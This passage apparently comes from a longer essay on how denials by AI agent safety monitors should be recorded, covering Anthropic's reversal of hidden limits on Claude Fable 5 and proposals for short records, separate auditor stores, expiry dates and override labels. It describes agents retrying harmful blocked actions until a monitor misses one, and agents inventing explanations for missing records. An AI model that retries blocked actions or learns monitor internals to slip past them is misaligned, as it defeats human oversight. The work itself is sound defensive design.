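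In June 2026 Anthropic reversed a decision to hide some of its safeguards. They were hidden from users rather than from later runs, but the episode shows the harm concealment can do. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with a 319-page document on its safety. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it limits the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure, without showing this to the user. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its safeguards for cybersecurity and biology were visible.

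*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that within hours, researchers and developers objected that someone could receive a deliberately weakened answer and never know. The critics included safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. A day after the release, the company apologised and promised to make the safeguards visible. Flagged requests would go to an older model, Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user, and API users would receive a reason for each refusal. The restriction remained in place, according to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

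Anthropic's explanation, which Willison reproduces, resembles the argument against readable verdicts. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, with very few false positives, so Anthropic could release the model sooner. The company concluded that hiding the safeguard had been "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the checks.

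By September 2026, work on frontier language models was among the categories with the lowest false positive rates, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Anthropic gives no figures, but its visible check for this work was apparently at least as precise as its visible checks for other subjects.

The backlash was large even though the limits affected very few requests. Once users know that a company secretly weakens some answers, they have reason to suspect any poor answer. Similarly, a developer whose company secretly filters an agent's records could not tell whether the agent ignored a warning or never received it.

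The Fable 5 episode is evidence against deceiving people about a safeguard, but only weak evidence about limiting what an agent can read. A company could withhold the monitor's reasoning from its agents and tell its developers that it does so. The developers could then ask to see the full record, which Fable 5's users could not do.

### Three records of Monday's block

Suppose the monitor denied Monday's migration because the developer had not authorised any change to the production database. The company could leave Tuesday's run no record of the denial, a short note such as "Production migrations need approval. Ask the database team before applying one," or the full verdict, with the command, the rule and the monitor's reasoning.

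| Record | What it prevents | What it discloses | Whom it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | A false alarm becoming a lasting rule | Nothing about the monitor | Tuesday's run, and a developer who assumes the agent knows about Monday |
| Rule and whom to ask | Repeat attempts, if the run follows it | That a rule exists and who can approve an exception | A run that takes a false alarm for company policy, and an auditor who has no other record |
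| Full verdict | Repeat attempts, and a second search for the cause | The blocked command and what the monitor looks for | A run that treats the monitor's reasoning as a complete list of what was wrong |

Leaving no record works best when the denial was a mistake, as most of Claude Code's denials may be. When the denial was correct, the company depends on the monitor to catch every new attempt. Suppose five later runs try the same harmful migration and the monitor misses each attempt with a probability of 17%, its rate for real overeager actions. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

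1 − 0.83⁵ = 61%.

The true figure is probably lower, because a monitor tends to judge similar commands in the same way. But avoiding a one-line warning does not justify even a modest chance of an outage.

If the company hides the record, a message that some records are restricted would be more honest than a filter that silently returns nothing, and it would reveal little. Without that message, if Tuesday's run searches for earlier migrations and finds none, the agent may invent an explanation, as agents did with the faulty tools in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*.

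The short record helps most when the agent can meet the missing requirement. In the *LEANGUARD* experiment, recoveries came from that kind of feedback. The record also limits the harm from a false alarm, because the database team can correct the mistake when the agent asks. But someone has to write the record, because a verdict that names the rule "Production Deploy" doesn't identify who can approve a deployment. If nobody has confirmed the rule, the record should state that a monitor denied the action, not that the company forbids it. An agent working overnight with nobody to ask may have to leave the task unfinished.

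The full verdict is the most useful record for repairing the script or recognising a false positive, but some of its detail isn't needed for either. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent that tries to publish a report containing personal identifiers. The feedback names the prohibited disclosure and recommends removing the identifiers. A later run could use that advice without knowing how the monitor scored the action. A prompt in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) likewise gives the agent the risk the monitor flagged but not its severity rating, and the agent decides whether to refuse or revise the action. A company could therefore keep the recommended fix in the agent's record and leave out the scores and the reasoning.

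Nobody appears to have compared these three records in later runs. *Predictive Safety Guardrails* includes a condition that removes the explanation, policy information, suggested actions and risk score together. An experiment on stored records could remove these parts one at a time to find out which help an agent and which mostly give it information about the monitor.

Full verdicts can also cause new blocks. According to Anthropic, the safety checks on Fable 5 review everything the model reads, including memory and files, so text the user never typed can trigger them. A detailed account of blocked security work might trigger the same check in a later session, though a short record would be less likely to.

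### Separate stores and read permissions

A company can give agents the short record and auditors the full verdict by keeping them in separate stores. In Claude Code, a script called a PermissionDenied hook can run when auto mode denies a call, and it receives the call's exact input, according to Anthropic. The script could fill the auditors' store by sending each denial to a server that agents cannot reach. It also runs when the classifier gave no verdict, so the auditors' store should distinguish those cases from real judgements.

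Copying denials to a server would not remove them from the developer's machine, because Claude Code would still save them there in transcripts that auto mode lets later runs read. Later runs of Codex can also read its review transcripts. By default, neither product keeps these records separate from the files that later runs can read. NVIDIA's OpenShell comes closer to this separation because it keeps its connection log in a gateway outside the agent's sandbox.

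Real separation therefore depends on read permissions. In Claude Code, administrators can set deny rules that apply before the classifier runs and that users cannot override. Such a rule could cover the transcript folder, though it would also interfere with looking up a previous conversation. Keeping the verdicts on a separate server with access controls would be more secure, and later runs could still read local transcripts of ordinary work if the harness could strip the verdicts from them. No vendor described here documents such a setting, and nobody has tested whether separation changes how later runs behave.

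A separate store can also leave people uninformed. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when Fable 5's safeguards passed a prompt to Opus 4.8, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer's text. Evaluators who wanted to know which model had answered had to search the logs. A short record should therefore include an identifier for the full verdict, so that an auditor can find the verdict and a developer can request it.

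### Expiry dates

Copilot and Claude Code already delete old records based on age or use, but these are poor guides to whether a prohibition still applies. A ban meant to last until a release should end then, even if the release is tomorrow, while a ban on deleting customer data should remain even if it rarely comes up.

Claude Code handles this better within a session. If a user says to wait for a review before deploying, the classifier blocks deployments until the user lifts the restriction in a later message. Anthropic says the agent's own judgement that the condition has been met does not lift it. A stored prohibition could work similarly, with an expiry date that prompts someone to renew or withdraw it. Until that person answered, a later run would treat the rule as uncertain and ask before acting.

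A company could let full verdicts expire sooner than the rules they cite. After it updates its monitor, the reasoning in an old verdict may no longer describe how the monitor works, and the blocked command recorded there may still contain private data. Nobody has tested how long either kind of record should last.

### Human review before a note becomes permanent

Some products ask a person before an agent saves something for later use. Copilot has a permission prompt for storing a memory. Willison explains that an agent for Datasette, his tool for exploring databases, can save a query only after a person has seen the query's full text, name and visibility and clicked "Yes". But Claude Code's automatic memory and Azure SRE Agent's summaries need no approval.

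Approval helps only if people read what they approve. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users accept 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This gap doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, since plans may need changing more often than commands do, but it is still a reason not to add another prompt after every denial. A developer could instead review a short list of proposed rules once a week, with the original denial beside each one.

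Such a review would suit rules that affect a whole team, because one mistake in them can mislead many runs. No study cited here measures how often reviewers catch a false rule in an agent's notes. Testers in Anthropic's study let most of the dangerous commands through, so a company should measure how often its reviewers catch false rules before relying on them.

### Marking overturned denials

A label showing that someone overturned a denial would address false positives most directly. Codex does something similar within the current session, adding an approval marker when a user overrides a denial. According to OpenAI, the reviewer sees the marker but can still deny the action if policy doesn't allow the override.

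In Claude Code, a user or a PermissionDenied hook can permit the agent to retry a denied action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code ignores the hook's permission if the classifier reached no verdict. Neither company documents a label that stays attached to a denial when a later run retrieves that denial.

An earlier illustration had about 8 correct denials and 40 false ones, so a later run should have put the chance that a given denial was correct at 17%. Suppose users overturn 30 of the false denials and, by mistake, 1 of the correct ones. Among the denials without a label, the share that are correct is then

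7 / (7 + 10) = 41%.

Labels would therefore also make the unlabeled denials more informative, but only if someone had reviewed them. In an unattended run, nobody has, so a missing label means nothing. A useful record would show whether a person upheld or overturned each denial, or whether nobody reviewed it.

The wording of the label also matters. A user may approve a production migration once because the shop is closed that night. Requiring approval is still correct in that case, and the approval doesn't make the next migration safe. An accurate label would be "The user approved this action once, on Monday." Labeling the block a "false positive" could lead a later run to ignore a rule that still applies.
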